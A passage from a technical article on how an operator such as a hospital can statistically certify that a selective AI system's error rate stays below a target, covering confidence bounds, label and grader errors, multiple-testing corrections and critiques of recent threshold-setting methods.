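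To give this system a better chance of passing, the hospital has to allow some errors, which requires more answers. With 1,941 accepted answers, the upper bound stays within 1% if no more than 12 are wrong. At a true error rate of 0.5%, the assistant would make about 10 errors on average and pass 82% of the time. At 30% coverage, this test requires 6,470 cases.

The number of labels needed grows quickly as the true error rate approaches the target. At a true rate of 0.8%, the test would need roughly 14,000 accepted answers for an 80% chance of passing. At 0.1%, 473 answers with one error allowed are enough for a 92% chance. An operator who is short of labels may therefore do better with a stricter threshold than the target seems to require, even though this reduces coverage somewhat.

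### An older answer from biometrics

Engineers who test fingerprint readers and voice recognition faced the same problem long before language models. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Biometric Testing Best Practices, Version 2.01*, recommend both the rule of three and Doddington's *rule of 30*. Under the rule of 30, a test needs at least 30 errors to give 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed rate. A count of rare errors has a standard deviation of about its square root, so the 90% margin for 30 errors is 1.645 × √30, or about 9 errors, which is 30% of the count. If a test finds 30 errors in 3,000 trials, we can therefore be 90% confident that the true rate is between 0.7% and 1.3%.

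The rule is meant for measuring an error rate, whereas the operator of a selective system usually wants to show that the rate is below a limit. Thirty errors in 3,000 answers would not support a claim that the rate is below 1%, because the upper bound on the rate is 1.35%. A test of that size supports the claim only if it finds 20 errors or fewer. But the rule is useful for an operator who has to tell users what error rate to expect. Greater precision takes many more answers. In Iyer's table, a margin of 10% requires 276 errors, or about 27,600 answers at a 1% error rate.

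Iyer also warns against misreading this as advice to keep testing until 30 errors turn up, because the size of the test is then random and nobody can plan for it in advance. He recommends dividing 30 by the developers' target error rate, which gives 3,000 trials for 1% and 30,000 for 0.1%.

All these numbers assume independent trials. Mansfield and Wayman call both rules over-optimistic because of this assumption. Ten attempts by each of a hundred people are weaker evidence than one attempt by each of a thousand, so they advise testers to recruit as many people as possible and only then collect several attempts from each. The hospital could have a similar problem if it wrote 30 drug questions and worded each in ten ways. If the system always gets all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong, 300 answers without an error are only as much evidence as 30, and the upper bound is 9.5%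 instead of 1%.

### Labels have to be better than the target

Mansfield and Wayman also warn that mistakes in collecting the data may easily be more common than mistakes by the device. If a volunteer presents the middle finger instead of the index finger, the tester may count the fingerprint reader's correct rejection as an error. With language models, the equivalent is a wrong reference answer or a grader who misjudges the model's answer.

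The effect on a measured error rate follows from a standard formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives in slightly different notation. Let r be the true selective risk, s the share of wrong answers that the grader catches (the *sensitivity*), and a the share of right answers that the grader marks wrong (the *false-alarm rate*). Then

observed rate = s × r + a × (1 − r)

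If the grader catches every error but marks 2% of right answers wrong, a system with a true error rate of 0.5% will appear to have a rate of about 2.5% (0.5% + 2% × 99.5%). Even a perfect system would appear to be wrong on 2% of its answers, and would have a 0.2% chance of getting through a test of 299 answers without an apparent error.

Now suppose the grader never raises a false alarm but misses half the errors. A true error rate of 1.8% then looks like 0.9%, and the hospital approves a system that makes nearly twice as many errors as it allows. This mistake is more dangerous because the hospital can't detect it from the result. Labelling more answers with the same grader doesn't help, since the upper bound just gets closer to 0.9%. If the hospital knew that the grader missed half the errors, it could require an observed rate below 0.5%, which takes 598 answers with no apparent errors.

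False alarms, which are right answers marked wrong, distort low error rates most. At a true error rate of 0.5%, there are 199 right answers for every wrong one, so a false-alarm rate of 0.5% roughly doubles the apparent error rate. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, 1,000 accepted answers would contain 5 real errors and about 20 false alarms, so most of the apparent errors would be false.

### Label error in public test sets

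Few public test sets are accurate enough for a 1% claim without further checks. Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets were wrong. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, notes that wrong answer keys limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU, a set of exam questions, to about 96%.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the original labels of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with two independent human relabelings. The original labels are wrong for 11.1% of images according to the first relabeling and 15.7% according to the second. For CIFAR-10, a comparison with about 50 human votes per image gives a label error rate of 0.8%, which is still most of a 1% error allowance.

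Wrong labels are also concentrated among the cases that strong models appear to get wrong. Guo found 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group misclassified. Of the images for which relabeling gave a clear answer, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of case a tester would hope to find. Traub and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the most confident errors of their image classifiers.

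Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples from fifteen widely used language-model test sets so that a reliable model could score 100% (*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, 2025). They corrected wrong answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One removed question describes ten cattle stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls". In SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, they removed 27 of 300 questions and corrected the answers to 3 more. They removed 41 to 86 of 250 questions in each of three reading-comprehension sets.

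Cleaning the SVAMP sample reduced the models' average measured error rate from 6.3% (18.8 errors in 300 questions) to 1.6% (4.3 in 273). The remaining errors were genuine, and the researchers had previously been unable to see them among the bad questions. An operator with a 1% target would need the cleaned version to judge whether these models meet it.

Specialised test sets can have more label errors. MedCalc asks models to compute clinical scores from patient notes. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that automated auditors flagged 279 of MedCalc's 1,047 test cases (26.6%) as likely label errors, though some of those flags may be mistaken. In one case, the model that had extracted the reference values seemed to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the question applied a correction for high blood sugar to a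 patient whose blood sugar was low. The right response to that question is to abstain, so the original answer key penalises a selective system for abstaining correctly.

### Language models as graders

Experts are expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to grade the answers. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) did this in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, which tests a system that decides whether another model's answer is right, searches the web when it is unsure, and abstains if it remains unsure. They used the Clopper–Pearson bound to set the system's thresholds for target error rates between 5% and 25%. The system's average error rate stayed at or below the target in every configuration.

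But in the main results, a language model with 7 billion parameters supplied the "true" labels by comparing the answers with references. The reported error rates therefore measure disagreement with this grader. If the grader were wrong on 3% of the accepted cases, a measured error rate of 5% could correspond to any true rate from 2% to 8%. An uncertainty of three percentage points may be tolerable when the target is 20%, but it would make a claim of 1% meaningless.

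Some graders miss far more defects than their users probably assume. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language model screening the conversations of AI agents that handle transactions caught about 20% of the known kinds of defect. With a grader that catches 20% of errors, a true error rate of 5% would look like 1% if it raised no false alarms. On one of the paper's datasets, the grader reported no defects, and no correction formula can recover a true rate from that. The paper concludes that a reported rate near zero is uninformative when the grader misses this many defects.

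A much better grader can still be too inaccurate for low targets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested whether a language model could recognise similar pairs of comments on scientific papers. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. If a grader marked correct answers as wrong at that rate, every system would appear to be wrong on at least about 3% of its answers. The rate is also uncertain, because 3 in 94 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.9% to 8%.

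### Re-checking both kinds of verdict

Re-checking only the answers that the grader marked wrong can lower the measured error rate but never raise it, because it can clear false alarms but can't find errors that the grader missed. Evaluators tend to do this when the measured rate looks too high. Suppose 12 of 1,000 accepted answers are wrong, so the true error rate is 1.2%. The grader catches 4 of the wrong answers and also marks 6 right answers wrong, which gives a measured rate of 1.0%. An expert who re-checks these 10 answers clears the 6 right ones, and the measured rate falls to 0.4%.

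Many audits of public test sets have this gap because full relabeling costs too much. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question that at least one of several models got wrong, and say their counts are lower limits, since all the models may give the same wrong answer as the key. The *Jais 3* audit selected questions in much the same way. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, checked only questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the key had a different one. An automated checker confirmed that the key was wrong on 23.8% of these, which the paper says isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark.

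Such audits can miss many bad questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) compared the responses of 114 models and flagged the questions on which more capable models were more likely to disagree with the key. Of the 874 flagged questions, 81% (about 710) were mislabelled or had no single best answer. The same was true of 3% of the roughly 18,300 other questions, so the audit missed about 550 bad ones. These figures are approximate because another language model classified the questions as good or bad.

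Land and Bikel also found one model that agreed with the answer key on 78% of the mislabelled questions they had detected, while its peers agreed on 38%. They suggest its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks. Re-checking only this model's apparent errors would leave most of those wrong labels in place, and the model would be credited for matching them.

A sound audit re-checks every apparent error among the accepted answers and a random sample of the apparent successes. The random sample has to be larger than one might expect. Suppose a cheap grader marks 72 of 3,000 accepted answers wrong, and an expert confirms 12 of those errors, or 0.4% of the accepted answers. If the expert also checks a random 300 of the remaining 2,928 answers and finds no errors, by the rule of three the hidden error rate among them could still be as high as 1%, so the total error rate could be well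 above the target.

To support a 1% overall error rate with 95% confidence, the hospital can divide the 5% chance of being wrong equally between the bounds for confirmed and hidden errors. The upper bound for confirmed errors is then 0.7%, which leaves 0.3% for hidden ones. To show that the hidden errors are within 0.3%, the expert would need to check a sample of about 1,200 answers and find no errors. If even three hidden errors remain among the 2,928 answers, the sample has only about a one-in-five chance of missing them all, and finding one would raise the bound above 0.3%. The cheap grader therefore saves expert time only if it misses very few errors. Otherwise, the hospital may as well have the expert label 1,941 answers directly.

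### Several graders, or a correction

Another remedy is to use three graders and take the majority verdict. If each grader marks 2% of right answers wrong and their mistakes are independent, the majority marks only 0.12% of them wrong. If each misses 10% of errors, the majority misses 2.8%. This triples the grading work unless the third grader sees only the answers on which the first two disagree.

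Real graders, however, tend to make the same mistakes because they read the same ambiguous question or rely on the same faulty reference. Errors can also pass from one test set to another. Land and Bikel found mistakes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in later benchmarks built from it, so two test sets may agree only because one was copied from the other.

Careful people disagree too. The two ImageNet relabelings that Guo used agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. School mathematics questions are easier to settle. Vendrow and colleagues compared their labels with another expert team's on 100 shared questions and found one difference, where an expert had changed a right answer to a wrong one. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that even expert review of simple questions can have an error rate near 1%.

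An evaluator who knows how often the grader errs can solve the earlier formula for the true rate, which gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimate*:

true rate = (observed rate − a) ÷ (s − a)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with a and s estimated from human-labelled cases. At low error rates, the corrected estimate is very sensitive to a. If the observed rate is 2.5%, the grader catches every error and a is measured as 2%, the estimate is 0.5%. If a is really 1.5%, the estimate should be 1.0%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 answers that experts have labelled as right, more than the 1,941 needed for the direct test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when s − a is small, as it is for a weak grader.

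The same paper describes an alternative, PPI++, which starts from the error rate that people find in a sample and uses the grader only to adjust it:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the other answers − grader's rate in the sample)

Suppose experts find 0.8% of 500 answers wrong. The grader marks 2.4% of the same answers wrong and 2.0% of the answers the experts did not check, which suggests that the experts' sample was slightly harder than average. With λ = 0.5, the evaluator subtracts half of that 0.4-point difference, and the estimate falls to 0.6%. If the grader's false-alarm rate is constant, it cancels out in the subtraction. If the grader is poor, the evaluator can set λ near zero. The estimate is still very uncertain, because the 0.8% comes from only four wrong answers.

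Measuring a grader's error rates would be easier to justify if the hospital could reuse them for its next model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* says the Rogan–Gladen correction allows this in principle, provided the grader makes the same kinds of mistake on both models' answers. That assumption is especially doubtful for a selective system, because the wrong answers it releases are the ones that scored as confident, and these may well be harder for a grader to catch than ordinary errors. The hospital should therefore measure the grader's sensitivity on wrong answers that passed the threshold, although if the system errs on 1% of the answers it releases, an expert has to check about a hundred to find one.

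## Setting a threshold that holds the target

Once the hospital has labels it can trust, it can use them to choose a threshold. The obvious method is to try every threshold on the tuning set and take the loosest one whose observed error rate meets the target, called the *plug-in threshold*. With score B and a 1% target, this threshold releases about 316 of the 1,000 answers, 3 of them wrong. The observed error rate is just under 1%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 2.4%, and it would be higher if it accounted for the search over thresholds.

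### Why the plug-in threshold overshoots

Suppose a threshold releases 300 tuning answers and its true error rate is 2%. There is a 15% chance that no more than 3 of the 300 are wrong, so that the threshold appears to meet a 1% target. Trying hundreds of thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance, and taking the loosest one that passes favours thresholds whose observed error rate is below their true rate. More labels make the overshoot smaller but barely less frequent, because the observed rate at the chosen threshold is always close to the target, and the true rate is therefore above the target about half the time.

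Zhou and Wang measured how often this happens. In each of 100 repetitions they drew 200 tuning cases and 5,000 test cases from a simulated population, set a plug-in threshold for a 5% target and checked the error rate on the test cases. They did this for three populations, with overall error rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. Their tables show how often the threshold missed the target but not by how much. The last two columns here estimate that from the formula for the simulated population:

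| Overall error rate | Runs above the 5% target | Average coverage | Coverage with a true error rate of 5% | True error rate at the average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 85% | 86% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 73% | 40% | 35% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 70% | 17% | 12% | 7.0% |

When the error rate exceeded the target, it therefore typically did so by only one or two percentage points. But an operator who has promised 5% will break that promise at least half the time.

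Zhou and Wang also tested certified thresholds, which allow for chance and for the search for a threshold. The error rate never exceeded the 5% target with these thresholds, but this is weak evidence because the system answered at most 0.8% of the cases on average and so had little chance to make errors. The results for easier targets are more informative. With an overall error rate of 30% and a target of 20%, the system answered 48% of the cases under the best certified rule, and its error rate did not exceed the target in any of the 100 runs. With the plug-in threshold, it answered 83% of the cases, but its error rate exceeded the target in 59 runs.

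The pattern was similar on real data. Zhou and Wang tested one detector of AI-generated images and four scores for detecting faulty machines by sound, randomly splitting the data into tuning and test halves 50 times. The plug-in threshold exceeded its target in 34% to 52% of the splits for images and 20% to 68% for sounds, compared with 0% to 2% for the certified rules. But the sound scores were weak, with AUROCs of 0.65 or less, and the certified rules abstained on almost every sound at targets up to 20%. Random splits also make the tuning and test cases alike. Certified thresholds can fail too when the cases in use differ from the tuning set.

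### How to certify a threshold

To certify a threshold, the operator first chooses δ, the accepted probability that the threshold misses its target because the tuning set was unlucky. The procedure is then:

1. Fix the model, the score and the definition of an error.
2. List the candidate thresholds before looking at any labels. Unlabelled cases are enough to see how many answers each candidate would release.
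3. Count the answers released and the errors among them at each candidate, using the tuning set.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound for each candidate. With m candidates, allow each bound a probability of δ ÷ m of being too low, instead of δ.
5. Choose the loosest candidate whose bound is at or below the target.
6. If no candidate passes, declare the target unmet and release nothing.

Dividing δ by m in step 4 is the *Bonferroni correction*. Each bound has at most a δ ÷ m chance of being too low, so the chance that any of the m bounds is too low is at most m × δ ÷ m, or δ. The bound for the chosen threshold therefore has at most a δ chance of being too low, however the operator chose the threshold. An operator who fails to certify 1% can therefore look through the bounds and honestly report the lowest error rate they support.

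δ describes the tuning set, not individual answers. A hospital with an unlucky tuning set would run above the target on every shift until it chose a new threshold.

The Bonferroni correction makes certified thresholds conservative. Zhou and Wang set δ at 10%, which allows one run in ten to exceed the target error rate, but none of their 2,700 runs on the first simulated populations did. In many of these runs, the system answered nothing. In the others, the thresholds were conservative partly because neighbouring thresholds release nearly the same answers. Their bounds therefore tend to be wrong together, but the correction allows for them to be wrong separately.

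### What the search costs

Score B's top group has 300 answers and no errors. If the hospital had fixed that threshold in advance, the 95% upper bound would be 0.99%, just enough for a 1% target. If it was one of 20 candidates, each bound has to hold with 99.75% confidence and the result is

1 − 0.0025^(1/300) = 1.98%

The same 300 answers now support a claim of a 2% error rate, but not 1%. Certifying a 1% error rate with 20 candidate thresholds takes 597 answers without an error, which requires 1,990 cases if the system answers 30% of them.

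The number of error-free answers needed rises slowly after that, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Each doubling of the candidates adds about 69 answers at a 1% target. Comparing several scores also adds candidates. If the hospital tries 20 thresholds on each of five scores, it has 100 candidates and needs 757 error-free answers.

The hospital could instead split its tuning cases in half, use one half to pick a single threshold by any method, and compute one bound at the full 5% on the other half. The second half needs 299 error-free answers, so the two halves together need about 598, nearly the same as the 597 for 20 candidates. Splitting therefore needs fewer answers only when there are more than 20 candidates.

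Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reduces the number of tests in a different way. Its algorithm, *selection with guaranteed risk*, sorts the tuning cases by confidence and tests the middle threshold first. If the upper bound there meets the target, it tests a looser threshold next, and otherwise a stricter one, halving the remaining range each time. With 1,000 tuning cases the search takes 10 steps, so each bound gets a tenth of δ instead of a thousandth. At a 1% target, this reduces the number of error-free answers needed from 986 to 528.

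This saving depends on the true error rate falling as the threshold tightens. If it doesn't, chance can lead the search to test thresholds it otherwise wouldn't, and dividing δ by 10 may not allow for all of them. Confident errors at the top of the ranking can cause this problem.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats certification as a set of statistical tests. A candidate threshold passes its test if the data rule out a true error rate above the target. Any procedure that limits the chance of even one false pass to δ can be used, and the Bonferroni correction is the simplest.

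*Fixed-sequence testing* is often more efficient. The operator orders the candidate thresholds before seeing the labels, usually from strictest to loosest, and tests each one at the full δ. Testing stops at the first failure, and the operator uses the last threshold that passed. The procedure goes wrong only if it passes a threshold whose true error rate is above the target, which requires passing the first such threshold in the list. That threshold has at most a δ chance of passing its test. This holds even if the true error rate goes up and down along the list.

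But the operator has to choose a suitable starting threshold. Suppose the hospital tests score B on 1,000 cases with a 1% target, starting with the threshold that releases 300 answers. All 300 are correct, so the bound is 0.99% and the threshold passes. The next threshold releases 350 answers with about 10 errors and fails, so the hospital uses the first one, at 30% coverage. If the hospital had started at 350 answers, the procedure would have stopped with nothing certified. The same would have happened at 250 answers, because the bound is 1.19% even when all 250 are correct. At a 1% target, any starting threshold that releases fewer than 299 tuning answers is certain to fail.

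Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, compares the two corrections on requests to a voice assistant, with 549 tuning cases and δ at 10%. With a target error rate of 10% and the same bound for both, the system could answer 73.8% of the test requests under a Bonferroni correction for 100 thresholds and 94.0% under fixed-sequence testing.

However, Basu's target limits wrong answers per case received. This makes fixed-sequence testing much easier, because there are 549 cases at every threshold. The strictest threshold releases almost no answers, so it has almost no errors in 549 cases and passes easily. If the target were selective risk, that threshold would have almost no answers to support its bound. A 1% limit on Basu's measure is also weaker than a 1% limit on selective risk. The best rule met Basu's limit at 48.5% coverage, where up to 2.1%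 of the answers given can be wrong.

### Hoeffding, Clopper–Pearson and betting bounds

The number of answers needed also depends on which bound is used. A newer alternative to Hoeffding's inequality and the Clopper–Pearson bound is the *betting bound* of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. It tests whether the true error rate could be as high as R by using an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit of money and bets on each answer being right, at odds that would be fair if the error rate were exactly R. If the true rate is R or higher, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler reaches 20 units, the data rule out R with 95% confidence. The upper bound is the lowest error rate that the data rule out.

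The gambler may adjust each bet based on earlier results, so the order of the answers matters. Zhou and Wang put the answers in random order because sorting them by score would invalidate the bound.

This table shows how many error-free answers each bound needs at 95% confidence. The betting figures are calculated from Zhou and Wang's formula.

| Bound | 1% target, one threshold | 1% target, 20 candidates | 5% target, 20 candidates |
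|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 14,979 | 29,958 | 1,199 |
| Betting | about 310 | about 610 | about 125 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 299 | 597 | 117 |

The bounds rank in the same order when there are errors. In Zhou and Wang's simulation comparing the other two bounds, the betting bound averaged 15.6%, closer to Clopper–Pearson than to Hoeffding. In their main tests, which used 200 tuning cases and treated each one as a candidate threshold, the Hoeffding bound required 380 error-free answers to certify a 10% target. With only 200 cases available, even a perfect detector would have been rejected.

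Basu's results at the lowest target contradict the paper's claim that the betting bound is provably tighter than Clopper–Pearson. At a 1% limit, the system could answer 48.5% of the requests with Clopper–Pearson and 6.0% with betting. The likely cause is that Basu's formula caps each bet at half the amount Zhou and Wang allow. With 549 cases, Clopper–Pearson allows two errors at this limit, while the capped betting bound allows none.

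Clopper–Pearson is therefore the natural choice when every answer is either right or wrong. Betting is useful when errors have different weights, for example if the hospital counts a harmless slip as 0.1 and a dangerous dose as 1. Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply to such scores, and Hoeffding's inequality applies but needs far more data than betting.

### Taking the loosest passing threshold without a correction

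Some recent methods compute a proper upper bound at each threshold but don't correct for the search. In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) filter language models' answers to questions by an uncertainty score. They compute a Clopper–Pearson or Hoeffding bound at the full δ of 5% for each threshold and take the loosest threshold that passes. They argue that this needs no Bonferroni correction because the true error rate typically doesn't fall as the threshold loosens.

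Even if the error rate rises steadily as the threshold loosens, that does not justify skipping the correction, because many thresholds may have error rates above the target. If any of them passes by luck, the method will choose that one or a looser one.

The paper's formula also requires every stricter threshold to pass, which would solve the problem by making the method a fixed-sequence test. But the strictest threshold releases a single answer, and even if that answer is right, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 95%. Taken literally, the formula would never certify a low target. The paper's description of how to implement the method omits the requirement about stricter thresholds and takes the loosest threshold that passes.

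In the worst case, the true error rate is just above 1% at every threshold. Without the correction, an operator who checks every threshold that releases up to 1,000 tuning answers then has about a 12% chance of finding at least one that passes at a 1% target, instead of the intended 5%. The excess should be smaller when the error rate rises steeply with coverage, because fewer thresholds are then close enough to the target to pass by luck.

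COIN is meant to ensure that at least 95% of tuning sets give a threshold that meets the target error rate. The experiments don't settle whether it does. Wang and colleagues report that the error rate stayed below the targets when averaged over 100 random splits, but an average doesn't show how often the threshold missed the target.

Another of their results hints at how often the system missed the target. They measured the share of correct answers that the system kept, and recorded it as zero for any split where the test error exceeded the target. For one model at a 25% target, this share averaged 0.92 with Hoeffding and 0.79 with Clopper–Pearson. Clopper–Pearson always allows a threshold at least as loose as Hoeffding's, so it should keep at least as many correct answers. If both versions used the same splits, the lower average can only come from splits recorded as zero, so the Clopper–Pearson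 version must have exceeded the target in at least 13% of all splits.

That still doesn't refute a 95% guarantee, since test error also varies by chance. When the tuning and test halves are the same size, a rule whose *true* error rate exceeds the target for exactly 5% of tuning sets would show an error rate above the target on the test half about 12% of the time.

An operator can easily repair COIN by applying the Bonferroni correction, or by choosing in advance a starting threshold that releases enough answers and stopping at the first failure.

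### Three kinds of guarantee

Papers on threshold setting use similar language for promises of very different strength. For a 1% target, they mean:

| Guarantee | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High probability | At least 95% of possible tuning sets give a threshold with a true error rate of 1% or less (for δ = 5%). |
| On average | The error rate is 1% or less when averaged over all possible tuning sets. |
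| Asymptotic | The error rate approaches 1% or less as the tuning set grows without limit. |

The procedures above are designed to give the high-probability guarantee, which a hospital needs because it has one tuning set and will use the resulting threshold for months. Under an average guarantee, half the possible tuning sets could lead to an error rate of 0.5% and half to 1.5%, and the hospital wouldn't know which kind it had. An average guarantee may be enough for a company that sets thresholds for hundreds of hospitals and cares about the total number of errors. An asymptotic guarantee gives no definite bound on the error rate for a tuning set of 1,000 cases.

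### Why conformal risk control doesn't cover selective risk

The best-known method with an average guarantee is *conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues presented in a 2024 paper of that name. It assigns each case a loss between 0 and 1 and requires that the loss can never rise as the threshold tightens. Wrong answers per case received satisfy this condition. A case has a loss of 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and tightening the threshold can only withhold that answer. The method chooses the loosest threshold for which

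(total loss on the n tuning cases + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is an error. With 999 tuning cases and a 1% limit, the system may release up to 9 wrong answers on the tuning set.

This works because the real threshold, chosen without the next case, is never looser than the one someone would choose if they also knew that case's label. That person would choose the loosest threshold whose average loss over all n + 1 cases met the limit. If the cases arrive in no particular order, the next one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold is within the limit. Tightening the threshold can't raise the loss, so the expected loss at the real threshold is within the limit too.

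The last step fails for selective risk because a stricter threshold can raise it. If 1 of 100 released answers is wrong and a stricter threshold withholds 10 right ones, selective risk rises from 1% to 1.1%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) expresses this as a loss for each case: 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and α for an abstention. The average loss is at most α exactly when selective risk is at most α. But withholding a right answer raises the loss for that case from 0 to α, and the original method can then fail arbitrarily badly.

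An operator could avoid the problem by limiting wrong answers per case received instead, but at low coverage that is a much weaker promise.

### A disputed guarantee on average

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, claim an average guarantee for selective risk that holds for any size of tuning set. Their method takes the loosest threshold for which

errors + 1 ≤ α × answers released

At a 1% target, this method requires only 100 error-free answers, a third of what Clopper–Pearson needs for a single threshold. The proof borrows its argument from conformal risk control and treats the tuning cases and the new case as interchangeable at the chosen threshold. They aren't, because only the tuning cases were used to choose it. Conformal risk control normally closes this gap with a step that requires the loss never to rise as the threshold tightens, a condition that doesn't hold here.

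A simple example contradicts the theorem. Suppose every answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the score is unrelated to which ones are. Whatever the threshold, 2% of the answers released will be wrong, so a system with a 1% target should release none. But in 13% of tuning sets the 100 most confident answers will all be right, and LEC will then set a threshold that releases answers. Across the tuning sets where this happens, the system's error rate is 2%, twice the target. A certified threshold can also let this system answer by luck, but it does so for at most a share δ of tuning sets.

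LEC did much better on real questions. With thousands of tuning cases and targets of 5% and above, its average error rate over 500 random splits stayed below the target. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one model had an average error rate of 4.97% at a 5% target. On TriviaQA at the same target, another model kept 72% of its right answers with LEC and 62% with a Clopper–Pearson bound. The tradeoff is that the error rate was probably above the target in nearly half the splits, since the average was so close to it.

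Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, use an equivalent constraint but claim a weaker guarantee. They note that the standard theorem for conformal risk control doesn't apply directly, because releasing a right answer lowers the loss and releasing a wrong one raises it. Their method accepts a threshold only if every stricter candidate also passes, with a small margin that shrinks as the tuning set grows. As with COIN's formula, the strictest candidate must still release enough answers. At a 1% target, it must release about 99 tuning answers without an error.

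Lin and Dong guarantee control of the error rate only asymptotically. In tests with a 15% target, their system's error rate averaged 14.3% on conversational questions and 13.8% on medical examination questions. It answered 6 to 7 percentage points more of the questions than a system using a Hoeffding bound, but a Clopper–Pearson bound, which is tighter, would have been a harder comparison.

### Correcting for an unstable threshold

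Angelopoulos instead measures how much the chosen threshold depends on single cases. If removing one case from the tuning set hardly changes the threshold, treating the new case as interchangeable with the tuning cases introduces little error. He calls the allowance for this error β and proves that selective risk is at most α on average if the threshold keeps the average loss at or below α − β.

For selective systems, he shows that β is at most

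2 × (1 − α) × K ÷ (n + 1)

for targets below 50%. K is the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the ranking when one case is removed, averaged over tuning sets. This bound is costly at low targets. With 1,000 tuning cases and a 1% target, an average K of 5 gives a β of 0.0099, almost the whole target. K is large when the observed error rate stays close to the target over a long stretch of the curve. Score A at a 3% target is an example, because its curve is flat at 3% up to 50% coverage and one case more or less could move the threshold across much of that range.

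In practice, Angelopoulos estimates β by bootstrapping the tuning set, removing one case at a time and averaging the change in loss. On ImageNet, with 1,000 tuning cases and a 10% target, the estimate of β was 0.006. Accuracy on the answers given was very slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. *Learn then Test*, with δ at 10%, was more conservative than either, and its results varied more between tuning sets. This is expected because the method is designed to meet the target for 90% of tuning sets, not only on average.

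Angelopoulos concludes that the uncorrected method is essentially safe in this example. That conclusion may be too optimistic for a system with low coverage. His formula for the uncorrected method adds β to the permitted error rate, but β applies to the average loss over all cases. The excess in selective risk can therefore be as large as β ÷ coverage, which is more than three times β at 30% coverage.

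A β of 0.006 would also matter far more at a 1% target. With 1,000 tuning cases, it allows 6 fewer errors than the plug-in threshold would, so the system would have to release 600 tuning answers without an error before any threshold passed. Clopper–Pearson with 20 candidates needs about the same number, 597, and gives a stronger, high-probability guarantee. Angelopoulos also notes that nobody has yet proved that the bootstrap estimate of β is reliable. For a hospital with one tuning set and a 1% target, the corrected Clopper–Pearson bound is the better-supported choice.

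## Testing whether the target was met

A certified threshold limits the true error rate, but the limit depends on the tuning set and on the assumption that future cases will resemble it. Before the assistant answers real questions, the hospital should test it on new labelled cases, keeping the threshold fixed, and count the errors. The hospital then has three percentages that are easy to confuse: the target, the bound computed on the tuning set and the error rate observed in the test.

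### The target, the bound and the observed rate

Gogulapati's *ShiftGuard* reports all three. Gogulapati trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10, which got 92.92% of the test photographs right, and compared five scores for deciding which predictions to release. One score was the entropy of the class probabilities. The study used 1,000 tuning images to certify thresholds, with Clopper–Pearson bounds and a Bonferroni correction for 315 combinations of score, threshold and tuning-set size. With the entropy score and a 5% target, the results were:

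| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Target risk | 5% | The operator's requirement |
| Upper bound | 4.03% | 15 errors in 846 tuning answers, corrected for the search |
| Observed test risk | 2.05% | 174 errors in 8,482 test answers |

The observed rate is less than half the target, mainly because the bound had to allow for 315 combinations. For a single threshold fixed in advance, 15 errors in 846 answers would give a 95% upper bound of about 2.7%. The test gives a 95% upper bound of 2.3%, which is tighter than the tuning set could support because the test has ten times as many answers and only one threshold to check. An operator can state the 2.3% figure if nobody used the test images to choose the score or the threshold.

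At a 10% target, the same score released predictions for 9,397 test images, with an observed error rate of 4.45%. This result shows very little. The classifier was wrong on only 7.08% of all the images, so releasing every prediction would also have met the target.

The study used one training run and one dataset. This limitation matters more to someone choosing a method than to someone deploying this network on similar photographs. With the full tuning set, all five scores met both targets on the test images, but these ten results share a network, a tuning set and a test set, so they provide little more evidence than a single result. One success is weak evidence for a procedure because even a plug-in threshold meets its target about half the time.

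### What 300 answers can settle

The observed rate also varies by chance. Suppose the hospital tests its threshold on 300 new answers and compares the result with its 1% target:

| True error rate | Chance of 3 errors or fewer | Chance of 4 errors or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93% | 7% |
| 1% | 65% | 35% |
| 2% | 15% | 85% |
| 3% | 2% | 98% |

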